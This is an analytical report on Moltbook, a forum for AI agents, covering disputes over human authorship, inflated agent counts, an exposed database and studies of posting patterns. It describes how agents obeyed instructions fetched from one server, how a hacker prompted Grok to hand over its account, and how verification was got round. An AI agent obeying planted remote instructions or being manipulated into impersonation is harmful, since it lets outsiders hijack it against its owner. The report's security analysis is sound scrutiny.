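# How much of Moltbook was human? The dispute over its posts, its agent counts and Matt Schlicht's claims

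## What was Moltbook, and how could a person post there as an agent?

Moltbook is an internet forum for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions for an owner. Matt Schlicht, the chief executive of the software company Octane AI, launched it on 28 January 2026, and Meta bought it that March. The site looks and works much like Reddit. Members write posts, comment on them, vote them up or down, and gather in topic forums called submolts. Schlicht meant the members to be agents, and the homepage read "Humans welcome to observe". According to Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?*, only agents could post, comment or upvote. People could in fact write messages there themselves or get an agent to write them, but some early coverage mistook the rule for a technical restriction. The Week's *Moltbook* repeated that people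 could instruct their bots on how to sign up but were "unable to write messages themselves".

Schlicht built the site in days by having an agent write the software. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, he bought a Mac mini, installed the agent on it, named it Clawd Clawderberg after Mark Zuckerberg, and described to it a Reddit-like network that only agents could post to directly.

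By its own counter, the site grew quickly. On 30 January the homepage showed 32,912 agents, 3,130 posts and 22,046 comments (Willison 2026, *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*). By Monday 2 February it showed more than 1.5 million agents, although the security firm Wiz traced them to only about 17,000 owners. Some posts were practical; one agent, for example, described how it had learned to operate its owner's Android phone. The posts that spread on human social media were odder, and included musings on machine consciousness, a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism and proposals for a language that people could not read. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the site "one of the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen, and Elon Musk saw "the very early stages of the singularity" (both quoted in Li 2026, *The Moltbook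 Illusion*). 404 Media attributed the excitement to AI users who had convinced themselves that they were watching an uncontrolled experiment in agents talking to each other.

### From installation to post

Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software by the programmer Peter Steinberger. It was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot, and Moltbook takes its name from the latter. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw as a program that runs continuously on the owner's machine, connects to messaging apps and carries out tasks. The owner writes to it as they would to an assistant. A language model reads the message and picks the next action, such as sending an email or opening a web page.

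An owner sets the agent's character in plain English, in a file named SOUL.md that describes who the agent is and how it should talk. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that the software's standing instructions bring in this text at the start, so the agent doesn't choose whether to read it. If the owner describes a brooding philosopher in SOUL.md, the agent's posts will tend to sound like one.

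To join Moltbook, the owner sends the agent a message with a link to a file called SKILL.md and asks it to follow the instructions there. Version 1.7.0 of the file contains instructions for registering, posting, commenting and voting, with a sample request for each. All of these requests go to the site's API, which lets programs send data to Moltbook without using a browser. The agent first sends a name and a short description of itself, and the server replies with a claim link, a short verification code and an API key. The key is a secret string that identifies the account in every later request, so anyone who has it can post as that account.

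The agent then sends the claim link to its owner, who posts the verification code on their own X account. Moltbook said this step protected against spam and made people accountable for their bots, and it may have helped with both. The step confirms that a person with an X account has claimed the agent, but it is no evidence that a program will write the posts.

OpenClaw's heartbeat feature brought the agent back to Moltbook. It starts the model on a timer, by default every 30 minutes (or every hour with some kinds of login), and has it read a checklist in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. According to OpenClaw's documentation, if nothing on the list needs attention, the model returns a fixed acknowledgement, which the software discards. SKILL.md had the agent add an item to this checklist: if at least four hours have passed since the last visit to Moltbook, fetch further instructions from Moltbook's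 server, follow them, and note the time. An agent on the default timer would therefore wake about eight times for each visit. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of the files and found that Moltbook shortened the four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February.

When a visit is due, the agent downloads recent posts, and the model reads them and may comment, vote, write a new post or do nothing. If the model writes a post, the agent sends the server its API key, the name of a submolt, a title and the text, and the server publishes the post under the agent's name.

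No person wrote or edited that post, but people influenced it in several ways. The owner wrote SOUL.md. By default, the heartbeat also runs in the same session as the owner's ordinary conversations, so something the owner and agent discussed in the morning can appear on Moltbook that afternoon without anyone asking for it. Moltbook supplied the instructions, including a list of ideas to try, such as starting discussions about AI topics. Small details in these files mattered. Every sample post in the 41 archived copies that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined went to the submolt m/general, and 63.4% of all posts ended up there. From the start, Willison saw a danger in thousands of agents fetching and obeying instructions from one website, because anyone who controlled the website could redirect them all.

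### How a person could be behind a post

The easiest way for a person to post as an agent was to ask the agent to do it. The section of SKILL.md on this began "Your human can prompt you to do anything on Moltbook" and gave examples such as "Post about what we did today". It also told agents not to wait for the next heartbeat if their owner wanted something. An owner could leave the subject open, name a subject, or dictate the post word for word, and none of this broke the site's rules. OpenClaw also has a command that triggers a heartbeat on demand, so an owner could get a post immediately without appearing to have asked for it.

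A person could also post without an agent. Posting required an API key and a correctly formed request, but no part of the request had to come from a language model. Anyone could register an account, keep the key, and send their own text, using the sample requests in SKILL.md as a template. BGR's *New Social Media Site Showed AI Plotting The Singularity* notes that Reece Rogers, a reporter at Wired, tested this. For "I Infiltrated Moltbook" (February 2026), he copied the sample requests meant for agents and posted as one. Gizmodo's *It Turns Out ‘Social Media for AI Agents’ Is a Security Nightmare* reports that somebody had also put a ready-made tool for posting without an agent on the code-sharing site GitHub.

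A person could also post as somebody else's agent. For the first few days this took very little skill, because Moltbook had left its database open.

Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a service that hosts databases for websites. Sites that use Supabase normally include a public key in the code that visitors' browsers load. This is harmless if the database has rules limiting which records outsiders can read or change, but Moltbook had not turned those rules on. Jamieson O'Reilly, a hacker, found that anyone could use the public key to read the secret API key of every registered agent. The same records held the claim codes, so an outsider could also have claimed accounts that their owners had not yet claimed. 404 Media broke the story on 31 January. Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* (2026) reports that 404 Media's reporters checked the flaw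 by altering O'Reilly's own Moltbook account with his permission. O'Reilly said that two statements of database code would have fixed the flaw. He told Gizmodo that when he contacted Schlicht about it, Schlicht replied that he would have AI try to fix it.

Researchers at Wiz found the same flaw independently, and Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* gives a timeline of the repair. The researchers wrote to Schlicht at 21:48 UTC on 31 January and sent the details at 22:06. By 23:29 Moltbook had locked the tables with the agents' keys and the owners' email addresses, and by 00:13 on 1 February it had locked the private messages and votes. At 00:31 the researchers discovered that outsiders could still change any post. They had replaced the text of an existing post with a note about their test. Moltbook blocked such changes at 00:44, which also prevented Wiz from restoring the original text, and deleted the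 altered post some hours later. Moltbook made the last fix at 01:00, after another round of repairs to some tables that everyone had missed, a little over three hours after the first message.

An intruder with a stolen key could publish new posts in an agent's name, while one with write access to the database could also change the agent's existing posts without its key. The only intrusions that Wiz, Gizmodo and Tech Newsday describe are tests by researchers and reporters, and none of the three names a popular post that an intruder planted, though Tech Newsday is right that nobody can know how many of the early posts came from agents and how many from outsiders exploiting the flaw. Few people had a reason to steal an account unless they wanted a particular name, because there were two much easier ways to post whatever they liked.

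Accounts differ on whether Moltbook replaced the exposed keys. O'Reilly assumed it had not, since doing so would lock every agent out and Moltbook might have no way to send out new ones. Li reports that it did, and that the site went offline for about 44 hours and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand when it returned on 3 February. Li's account deserves more weight, because O'Reilly was guessing after Schlicht had stopped answering him. Replacing the keys could not have shown who wrote the posts already on the site.

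For his best-known stunt, which did not need the database, O'Reilly registered a Moltbook account under the name Grok-1, after the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. To verify the account, he needed a code to appear on Grok's X account. Grok replies to people on X, so O'Reilly prompted it to post the code, and Moltbook accepted the account as Grok's. "Now I have control over the Grok account on Moltbook," he said in an interview for *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* (Field, 2026). The claim step had worked as Schlicht designed it. It checked that the code had appeared on a particular X account, and O'Reilly had made that happen without owning the account.

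### One request, three kinds of post

A person might have typed the post "We need a language our humans cannot read" and sent it to the API, or told an agent to write something unsettling about secret languages. An agent might also have started on its timer, read a thread about privacy and written the post with nobody watching. In all three cases, the server would have received an API key, a submolt, a title and one line of text. A request sent with a stolen key would have looked the same. O'Reilly told Field that human authorship was "close to impossible to measure" because the posts arrive through an API and nobody can see what produced them. Wiz found no mechanism for checking whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. Moltbook did not add a puzzle meant to keep people out until later in February.

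Some of the missing information was on the owners' computers. OpenClaw handles a reply to the owner and a heartbeat as different kinds of turn, and its session transcripts can contain both. But the sample posting request in SKILL.md had no field for this information, and an owner with something to hide could have omitted or falsified it anyway.

This report uses separate names for the three versions of the post about secret languages. A human-written post is one that a person wrote and published under an agent's name. A human-prompted post is one that a model worded after a person told the agent to post, or what to post about. A self-initiated post is one that an agent made on its own schedule, without instructions for that post but within its owner's standing configuration. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, made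 much the same distinction in Fortune (2026), describing a "middle thing where it's written by AI, but a human guided the topic".

These kinds do not match the technical routes one for one. If an owner dictates a post and the agent passes it on, the post is human-written even though it came through OpenClaw. If someone has a chatbot write a manifesto and then sends it to the API by hand, it is human-prompted. The boundary between human-prompted and self-initiated posts is less clear. If an owner adds "praise my app every morning" to the heartbeat checklist, the resulting posts are best counted as human-prompted, even though a timer triggers them, because the owner gave an instruction for each one. Writing "you are fascinated by consciousness" into SOUL.md does not instruct the agent to make any particular post, though it makes posts about consciousness unsurprising.

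One account can also produce all three kinds of post in a day, so sorting whole accounts into human and machine is risky. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), a study of two months of Moltbook data, acknowledges that it cannot determine whether a given agent was fully autonomous, human-directed or human-operated.

Much of the dispute over Moltbook comes from treating the three kinds of post as one. Wiz's description of the network as "largely humans operating fleets of bots" was about who owned the accounts, though readers could easily take it to mean that people wrote the posts. Someone who sets up ninety agents and then forgets about them is operating a fleet, and every post from it could be self-initiated. Platformer argued from the volume of posts that bots had generated much of the site, and added that when the blogger Scott Alexander connected his own agent, its posts read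 much like the others. This is decent evidence that models did most of the wording, but not that they did so unprompted, because a model can word a human-prompted post as easily as a self-initiated one. WBUR (2026) pointed out that text can be AI-generated, like any chatbot's answer, without being autonomous. An enthusiast who said an AI had written some alarming post and a sceptic who said a person was behind it could therefore both be right.

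## How many people stood behind the agents, and how did Schlicht respond?

Wiz reported 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents per owner. News reports and academic papers have since repeated these figures, often as proof that the site was a sham.

Wiz's finding makes it very unlikely that more than a million people had each connected an assistant to Moltbook in under a week. It is much weaker evidence of how many agents a typical owner had. The average would still have been 88 if 16,999 owners had registered one agent each and one other owner had registered the rest with a script. Wiz found no limit on how fast anyone could create accounts, so a simple loop could register millions.

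Gal Nagli, the Wiz researcher who examined the database, had run such a loop and said he had registered a large share of the accounts himself. eWeek's *Inside Moltbook* cites a post on X in which he put the number at 500,000, all created with a single agent. In *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, an Associated Press report, Huamani (2026) writes that Nagli directed his agent to register 1 million. Nagli also told Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, that he could register a million in minutes.

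Nobody seems to have reconciled the two totals, and both rest on Nagli's word. If all his accounts were among the 1.5 million, excluding them lowers the ratio to about 59 agents per owner using the lower total, or about 29 using the higher. Wiz's article gives the 88-to-1 ratio without mentioning that one of the firm's own researchers may have created between a third and two thirds of the agents. If anything, Moltbook's count was more inflated than Wiz implied, and there is less reason to think that ordinary owners each ran dozens of bots.

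The ratio has a second problem, because an account had no recorded owner until a person claimed it. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the link to a human operator as optional. Unclaimed accounts probably counted towards the 1.5 million agents but not towards the number of owners. Dividing claimed agents by owners would be fairer, but Wiz did not publish the number of claimed agents. By June, Moltbook classed about 7% of its registered agents as claimed. If the same share had held in February, the 17,000 owners would have had about 107,000 agents, or six each. The real February share is unknown, so this only illustrates how far off the figure of 88 agents per owner could be.

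### Were there really 17,000 people?

Even the 17,000 is a count of owner records rather than people. Li extracted the X accounts listed as owners of Moltbook agents and found 18,651. Of these, 30.9% had no followers, and Li labelled them "burner" accounts that may have been created just for Moltbook. Another 6.7% had handles made of five letters and eight digits, a pattern typical of automatic account creation. Only 5.6% had 1,000 followers or more.

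One person with several throwaway X accounts would be counted as several owners, so the number of people could be well below 17,000. But a lack of followers is weak evidence that an account is a throwaway. Plenty of people use X only to read, and someone who joined X to claim a single agent would look the same in Li's data. Counting the people who registered agents but never claimed them would raise the number, since they do not appear among the owners.

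Li also looked for agents created in batches. Li removed trailing numbers and common endings such as "bot" and "ai" from each name, then grouped any three or more agents whose remaining names matched. Among the first 22,020 agents in the data, 6,823 (31%) fell into such groups. The largest had 167 agents with names based on "coalition_node", which looks like the work of one operator. Another had 125 agents named after "Gpt", a name that many unrelated owners could have chosen. The 31% is therefore better read as an upper estimate for batches with similar names. The method would miss an operator who gave every agent a different name.

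Two other numbers from the exposed database are easy to mistake for counts of owners. Wiz reported 35,000 exposed email addresses, but 29,631 of them belonged to people who had signed up for early access to a planned product for developers. Carrier Management, which ran Reuters' story, says more than 6,000 owners had their addresses leaked.

### Registered, verified and active accounts

Most registered agents had never posted. Platformer noted that when the homepage showed 1.5 million agents, they had made a little over 124,000 posts. Even if every post came from a different agent, only about one agent in twelve had posted.

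Several research teams have since counted the accounts that did write. Li covered posts up to 10 February. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a security study by 10a Labs, collected posts up to 13 February, and *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* covers the first two months. The longest series, in De Marzo, Marin and Garcia's *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), runs until 6 October.

| What the number counts | Number | Date in 2026 | Source |
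|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | over 1.5 million | 1 February | Moltbook's homepage |
| Owners in the database | about 17,000 | 31 January | Wiz |
| Accounts that had posted | about 39,500 | 13 February | *When Agents Talk* |
| Accounts that had posted or commented | 55,932 | 10 February | Li |
| Accounts that had posted or commented | 175,036 | 29 March | *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* |
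| Accounts that had posted or commented | 184,909 | 6 October | De Marzo and colleagues |
| Human-verified agents | 206,839 | 6 June | Moltbook's homepage |
| Registered agents | 2,895,874 | 6 June | Moltbook's homepage |

The two February counts of active accounts differ mainly because 10a Labs counted only accounts that had posted, while Li also included those that had only commented.

De Marzo and colleagues write that their active agents make up about 12% of registered accounts, but they divide a total from October by the 1.5 million registrations of early February. Dividing by the June registration figure instead gives a little over 6%. They also treat Wiz's ratio of agents to owners as confirmation that many accounts were inactive, but that ratio doesn't show how many agents post, since one owner could keep ninety of them active.

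The human-verified total is close to the number of accounts that ever wrote something, so 200,000 is a reasonable rough figure for the agents that people did more with than register. The two groups may not be the same accounts, however, and neither total shows how many were still in use. De Marzo and colleagues found that weekly active accounts peaked near 124,000 around the launch and then fell to less than a tenth of that. Almost everyone who was going to join had done so by the end of March, and the total grew by only about 10,000 in the next six months. That comparison is rough because two different teams collected the data, and De Marzo and colleagues' crawler missed about 15% of new posts from June onwards.

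### What Schlicht said

Schlicht first described Moltbook playfully. He wrote on X that he had wanted his bot to do more than answer emails, so he and the bot had built a place where bots could spend "SPARE TIME with their own kind. Relaxing." According to Michigan Public (2026), which carried NPR's report, he also said the agents on Moltbook were creating a civilization.

Audacy's *They're talking about us* summarises an interview in which Schlicht told NBC News he had wondered what would happen if he used his AI assistant to help build a social network for other agents. NBC reported that he had since "largely handed the reins" to the assistant. He told NBC that agents checked the site about every 30 minutes, although Moltbook's own instructions at the time called for a visit only every four hours.

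On Friday 30 January, Schlicht posted on X that he "didn't write one line of code" for Moltbook. In the version Wiz quotes, he said he only had a vision for the architecture and AI made it real. He meant to praise AI coding tools, but within days security researchers were citing the post to explain why nobody had noticed that the database was open.

Schlicht gave his fullest account on 2 February, the day Wiz published its findings, in an interview with TBPN, a live technology talk show. He said that nobody used the site for the first three hours, and that he had messaged a friend, begging him to sign up his bot. One of the hosts had seen the counter jump from 100,000 to a million and asked how the growth had started. Schlicht credited the rule that each agent "has to get paired with a human on x", which let people see others joining. But the jump the host described looks more like the result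 of a script than of word of mouth, and by the site's own later figures, about 93% of registered agents had no such pairing.

The same host said that the agents wrote about a narrow range of subjects, mostly about being AI agents, and asked whether Moltbook's prompts were responsible. Schlicht answered that Moltbook did not suggest what agents should do, and that the choice of topic was "entirely up to that AI agent on its own". He said an agent drew on its conversations with its owner, so the agent of someone who talked about physics would tend to post about physics. He was partly right, but he was wrong about the prompts, since SKILL.md did suggest subjects, including AI itself.

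Schlicht was more candid about owners' influence on their bots. Investors had asked him how to prevent it, and he called the idea "really stupid", because anyone could put a million bots in a simulation and the result would be boring. When the host described a version of the site with independent auditors and a guarantee that no human could post, Schlicht said it would be "the worst thing ever". He thought the site was appealing because agents did what their owners told them but could also act by themselves and sometimes surprise their owners. He resisted the host's comparison with telling a game character to be a wizard, and said that most owners had used their bots for ordinary work and then let them loose.

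Schlicht described an early case in which an agent created a forum for reporting bugs in Moltbook and other agents began posting useful reports there. "Maybe a person told them to do that, maybe not," he said, adding that he didn't really care, because it was great either way. That attitude is sensible for someone trying to fix a website, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to treat the posts as evidence of what agents do when left alone, and it fits poorly with his talk of a civilization.

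He also compared Moltbook to the television show Survivor, with the agents on an island and AI "producers" deciding where to point the cameras. People could then share what interested them on X, TikTok and YouTube. Under this plan, the public would see the entertaining posts, whatever the rest of the site was like.

The TBPN hosts did not ask about fake posts or inflated counts, and Schlicht did not bring them up. He did not immediately respond to Reuters, and did not respond to requests from NPR and the Associated Press. *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI's latest Pandora's box* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that his company, Octane AI, did not immediately respond either. Neither the TBPN interview nor any of these reports contains a direct answer from him to the charge that people were writing posts as agents or that the agent count was meaningless.

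Schlicht's silence is weak evidence of anything. He told TBPN that people were calling him nonstop, so he could easily have missed a reporter's message. But he did have a commercial reason to let the excitement continue. Lichtenberg points out that Octane AI sells AI agents to online shops, and that Moltbook was a superb advertisement for agents in general.

### What Moltbook changed

Moltbook closed the database and replaced the exposed keys, then made two changes related to who was posting and how many agents there were.

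In February Moltbook introduced a reverse CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for a language model and hard for a person. Anyone submitting a post had to solve a lobster-themed maths problem, written in deliberately garbled text, within a time limit. A language model can do this much faster than most people, so the puzzle hindered anyone who typed a post and sent it to the API by hand, as Wired's Reece Rogers had done.

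The puzzle did little to stop anyone with access to a chatbot. A person could write a post, have a script send the puzzle to a language model, and submit the model's answer with the post. A correct answer showed that a model was available when the post went up, but not that the model had written it. The puzzle also could not filter out posts that humans had prompted, because an agent posting on its owner's orders can solve it as easily as one acting on a timer.

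*When Agents Talk* adds that people could also solve the puzzle by hand. The study describes how people got past Moltbook's verification and ran two spam campaigns, which at their peak produced about 5,000 posts in a minute. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, whose data extend well past the puzzle's introduction, still found that Moltbook did not verify whether its agents were authentic.

The second change was to the homepage, which by late April showed human-verified agents separately from registered ones. On 29 April, 204,940 of the 2,888,068 registered agents were human-verified. This was an improvement, because visitors could now see how few of the advertised agents had a confirmed owner. But the label is easy to misread, because it means only that someone completed the claim step on X. If anything, human-verified agents have the best-documented connection to a person.

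### The sale to Meta

On 10 March 2026 Meta confirmed that it was buying Moltbook for an undisclosed sum. Goodwin (2026), the law firm that advised Octane AI on the deal, names Schlicht and Ben Parr as Moltbook's creators. Both were to join Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research unit. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* gave their expected start date as 16 March. Fortune (2026) compared the purchase to OpenAI's hiring of OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, the month before.

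In its statement, Meta praised the team's way of connecting agents through an "always-on directory" and said that the hires would open up new ways for agents to work for people and businesses. It made no claim about how many agents there were or whether they posted independently. *Meta Buys Moltbook, Bringing Founders to Superintelligence Labs*, a summary by the aggregator Particle.news, adds that Meta highlighted the system for verifying agents and tying them to human owners. This detail is less certain because the statement that The Next Web prints does not mention owners. It would fit the wording about a directory, which is useful only if people can tell whose agent they are dealing with. Schlicht had told TBPN that he wanted to build something similar, a central identity that agents could use to log in to other services, as people do with their Facebook accounts.

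Meta knew of the charge that people were posing as agents. In February its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said in an Instagram Q&A that he did not find Moltbook "particularly interesting", though the idea of humans sneaking onto the site and pretending to be bots amused him.

Moltbook stayed open under its new owner. Schlicht had predicted on TBPN that its members wouldn't get bored and leave, as they usually do on new social networks, because agents would keep posting. He was half right, since the site still received roughly 10,000 new posts a day in early October, but only a few tens of new agents a day were starting to write.

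## How much of the content did people write or prompt?

On 31 January Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote on X that "a lot of the Moltbook stuff is fake". He had looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. He linked two to people marketing AI messaging apps and said the third showed a post that did not exist. 9to5Mac quoted his message and said he had found the more widely cited posts to be fake.

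His evidence supported a narrower claim, since a link to a marketer suggests a motive but doesn't show who worded the post. Stewart was more careful when he told Field that people seemed to have written the posts or at least directed them. One of the agents had disclosed that its owner created ClaudeConnect, the app in question. That agent could have brought up private messaging unprompted, especially if its owner had been discussing the app with it that day.

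Reason (2026) was more cautious, writing that the missing post "may have never existed". Someone could have deleted it before Stewart looked, but a forged screenshot seems more likely, because anyone can make one in a minute.

### The post that Karpathy shared

Andrej Karpathy shared screenshots of a post calling for private spaces where people could not watch what agents wrote to each other. MIT Technology Review originally stated as fact that the post was fake and "written by a human pretending to be a bot". It later edited its article to attribute the claim to others. Business Today's *Moltbook hype unravels* (2026) quotes the original wording, but its headline extends the claim from that one post to Moltbook's viral posts in general.

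Platformer gave a different account, listing the screenshots that Karpathy quoted among the popular posts on X that had turned out to be fake. Nobody seems to have published a log or draft that would settle whether the screenshots were forged or showed real Moltbook posts written by a person, if either.

Peter Girnus, a security researcher, said on X that he had written the manifesto in 20 minutes. Complex's *Moltbook, a Social Network Platform for AI, Reportedly Had Humans Influencing It* repeated the claim but cautioned that it might not be true. Schenk (2026), in *Fact Check*, investigated Girnus's later story about owning eleven properties in the metaverse and found that he regularly posts boastful first-person stories about invented jobs. Girnus has posed as a vice president at OpenAI and as the "Director of National Sentiment Alignment" at the coffee chain Tim Hortons, and has admitted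 that an earlier post was satire. Schenk did not examine the Moltbook confession, but it fits this pattern and was probably satire too. Without corroboration, it is not evidence of who wrote the manifesto.

### Who had a reason to steer an agent?

The people Stewart identified had apps to promote, and others had crypto tokens. The Daily Dot reported that at least 19% of Moltbook's bots seemed to be launching coins. When Karpathy later toned down his praise, he complained of prompted and fake posts designed to turn attention into a share of advertising revenue. Jamieson O'Reilly, the hacker who had found the open database, told Field that some people were playing on fears of a robot takeover, though he had not investigated the viral posts himself.

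The clearest example of a prompted post comes from an X user called @KookCapitalLLC, who published screenshots of directing a bot to post its plan to "overthrow humanity". The screenshots show a single post that a person prompted but did not write, though the user offered them as proof that everything on Moltbook was "just humans posting through the backend".

Knowing why someone wanted a post made doesn't reliably show how much of it they wrote or prompted. Someone with a token to sell can type the advertisement, ask an agent to write it, or mention the token in the agent's SOUL.md and wait for the agent to post about it. The famous posts also aren't a fair sample of the site, because strange posts get shared and people who want attention have a reason to produce them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, Scott Alexander warned that any particularly interesting post might be human-initiated.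 Tracing a handful of famous posts to marketers therefore reveals little about the more than 200,000 posts that Moltbook had by 10 February.

### Estimates from larger samples

GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, published *We Analyzed 134 Moltbook Posts* after the site's sale to Meta. The company ran its detector on posts from a single crawl of the site and classified 117 (87.3%) as AI-generated, 7 as mixed and 8 (6.0%) as human-written, which leaves two unaccounted for. The 8 posts classified as human-written received about 42% of all the comments, with a median of 18 each, compared with 6 for AI posts.

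The low human share is more trustworthy than the finding about attention. Even if the 134 posts were a random sample, the true share of posts that the detector would call human could range from about 3% to 11%. GPTZero acknowledges that a few active threads can skew the 42% figure, and one or two could account for most of it. Its example of a human post was in Japanese, about the Liberal Democratic Party's strategy, and the detector may not work as well in Japanese as in English.

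A more basic problem is that a detector analyzes only the finished text, which doesn't show whether a person prompted it. The plan to overthrow humanity that @KookCapitalLLC ordered would correctly count as AI-generated, since a model presumably wrote it. GPTZero's 87.3% therefore includes both posts that people prompted and posts that agents initiated, in unknown proportions. The company suggests that people may be using ChatGPT to sound like AI, but its test would classify their posts as AI-generated too.

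A programmer who had published scripts for posting to Moltbook without an agent estimated that people had probably written two thirds of the 1,000 most popular posts. That is much higher than GPTZero's 6%, but the two figures could be compatible because the top 1,000 are a tiny and unusual part of the site. The same analysis flagged 93 of the posts as seeking power and attributed 54 of them (58%) to people. By its labels, AI-written posts were 1.43 times as likely as human-written ones to seek power. Those labels are guesses about authorship, but if they are right, they undercut the idea that people wrote the menacing posts and the agents were harmless.

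The Network Contagion Research Institute (NCRI) declined to estimate how much of the content people wrote or prompted. According to Li, it analysed about 47,000 posts from the first three days and judged authorship "fundamentally ambiguous", because people could influence posts in several ways that Moltbook's design could not prevent. Li objected that NCRI had treated this difficulty as a conclusion rather than a problem to solve, and tried to resolve it.

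### Li's timing test

Ning Li, of Tsinghua University, studied the timing of accounts' posts rather than their content. An OpenClaw agent visits Moltbook on a schedule, but a person can prompt it at any time. Li reasoned that agents would post at regular intervals if left alone, and less regularly if people prompted them.

For each account, Li calculated the coefficient of variation (CoV), the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, one that posts at random times scores about 1, and one that posts in bursts separated by long silences scores higher. Li treated a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and a CoV above 1.0 as a sign of human influence.

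The newest version of the study covers 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments, up to 10 February. Its results differ a good deal from those in Li's 7 February version.

| | 7 February version | Newest version |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the data | 91,792 | 226,938 |
| Posts needed to classify an account | 3 | 5 |
| Accounts classified | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| CoV below 0.5 ("autonomous") | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| CoV from 0.5 to 1.0 | 36.7% | 29.9% |
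| CoV above 1.0 ("human-influenced") | 36.8% | 54.8% |

The stricter minimum probably explains part of the change. An account with three posts has only two gaps, and gaps of 4 and 8 hours give a score below 0.5. Requiring five posts makes scores this low less likely to occur by chance, but excludes 82% of the accounts in the data. The 15.3% amounts to 1,510 accounts.

These figures are also shares of accounts, not posts. Accounts that Li labelled autonomous posted about twice as often as human-influenced ones, with a median of 11.3 posts a day against 5.0, so they probably wrote more than 15.3% of the content. The result in the newest version of Li's paper matches GPTZero's on attention. Threads started by human-influenced accounts drew an average of 24.3 comments, compared with 14.7 for those started by autonomous accounts. The earlier version found the opposite, with autonomous accounts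 slightly ahead.

### Where the viral themes began

Li also looked for the origins of six themes: consciousness, Crustafarianism, hostility to humans, crypto promotion, secret languages and the phrase "my human". For each theme, Li searched for keywords, found the earliest match and checked the CoV of the account that posted it. In the earlier version, Li traced three themes to irregular accounts and one to an account in the middle band. Li could not classify the other two because the accounts that first raised them had posted too little.

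The newest version counts four of the six as human-driven, adding hostility to humans. That theme's first author is still in the middle band, with a CoV of 0.881, but Li reclassified it using another criterion, whether a theme's share of posts more than halved after Moltbook's outage in early February. Anti-human posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06%.

Li did not apply this criterion evenly. "My human" fell more than consciousness did, yet Li attributed its decline to a disruption of Moltbook's own topic suggestions, which contained the phrase. Secret languages fell least, and Li classed that theme as mixed. That theme is the closest to the posts Stewart had linked to marketers, so the two best-known debunkings do not support each other, though both could be right, since marketers could have started a topic that agents then kept going. As Fortune (2026) explained, a post about robot consciousness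 enters the context of every bot that reads it and can lead to more posts like it.

The most quoted result, that no viral theme began with a clearly autonomous account, is weak evidence that people started those themes. Li could classify the first author for only four themes, and only 15.3% of all classified accounts counted as clearly autonomous, so four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time. The first post to match a theme's keywords also may not be where the theme began, because some of the keywords were very broad. Li's keywords for consciousness included "existence", and those for hostility to humans included "humans are".

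Li also saw signs of human authorship in the absurd humour of the post that founded Crustafarianism, which announced that 63 "Prophet seats" remained, but language models readily write this kind of humour.

### Four accounts and a third of the comments

Li's strongest evidence of human involvement comes from comments. Four accounts, named EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, wrote 131,399 (32.4%) of the 405,707 comments that Li had collected for the first period. Almost all of their comments with a usable timestamp date from 5 February. When two or more of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Their share of comments then dropped to 0.5%.

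Someone almost certainly ran these accounts with a script. Li's conclusion that it was one person is less certain, because the comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts. The 32.4% also depends on which comments Li collected. The accounts' 131,399 comments are about 3.4% of the 3.86 million that Moltbook recorded up to 10 February.

### Does irregular timing reveal a person?

Li's test relies on an agent posting regularly when left alone, but the heartbeat schedules only visits. If an agent posts at random on a fraction *p* of its visits, its CoV is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts on half its visits would score 0.71, in the middle band. To score below 0.5, it would have to post on more than three-quarters of its visits.

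The switch to half-hourly visits also fell in the middle of Li's data. An agent that posted at every visit might have ten four-hour gaps before the change and eighty half-hour gaps after it. Its CoV would then be 1.24, and Li would label it human-influenced even though it had followed its instructions perfectly.

The outage had a similar effect. An agent with nine gaps of 4 hours and one of 44 has an average gap of 8 hours, a standard deviation of 12 and a CoV of 1.5. Li describes discarding gaps shorter than one second but does not mention discarding the outage gap. When Li recalculated the scores within short windows after the restart, 47.9% of accounts looked autonomous from 3 to 6 February and 39.3% from 7 to 10 February, compared with 15.3% for the whole fortnight. Short windows can miss irregularity that shows up later, as Li points out, but they also exclude the outage.

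Li nevertheless uses the outage as the main validation of the test. Li found that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart were irregular, against 36.9% overall, and concluded that accounts run by people had returned first. The newest version repeats the 36.9% even though its own overall figure is 54.8%. And any account that posted both before the outage and soon after it has a gap of about two days in its record, which raises its CoV, so the early returners could look irregular because of the outage itself.

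Elsewhere in the newest version, Li says the autonomous share was high after the restart because heartbeat agents, which run on a timer, resumed before people re-engaged. That contradicts the claim that human-run accounts came back first. It also does not account for the replaced API keys, since these agents could not post until their owners had reconnected them.

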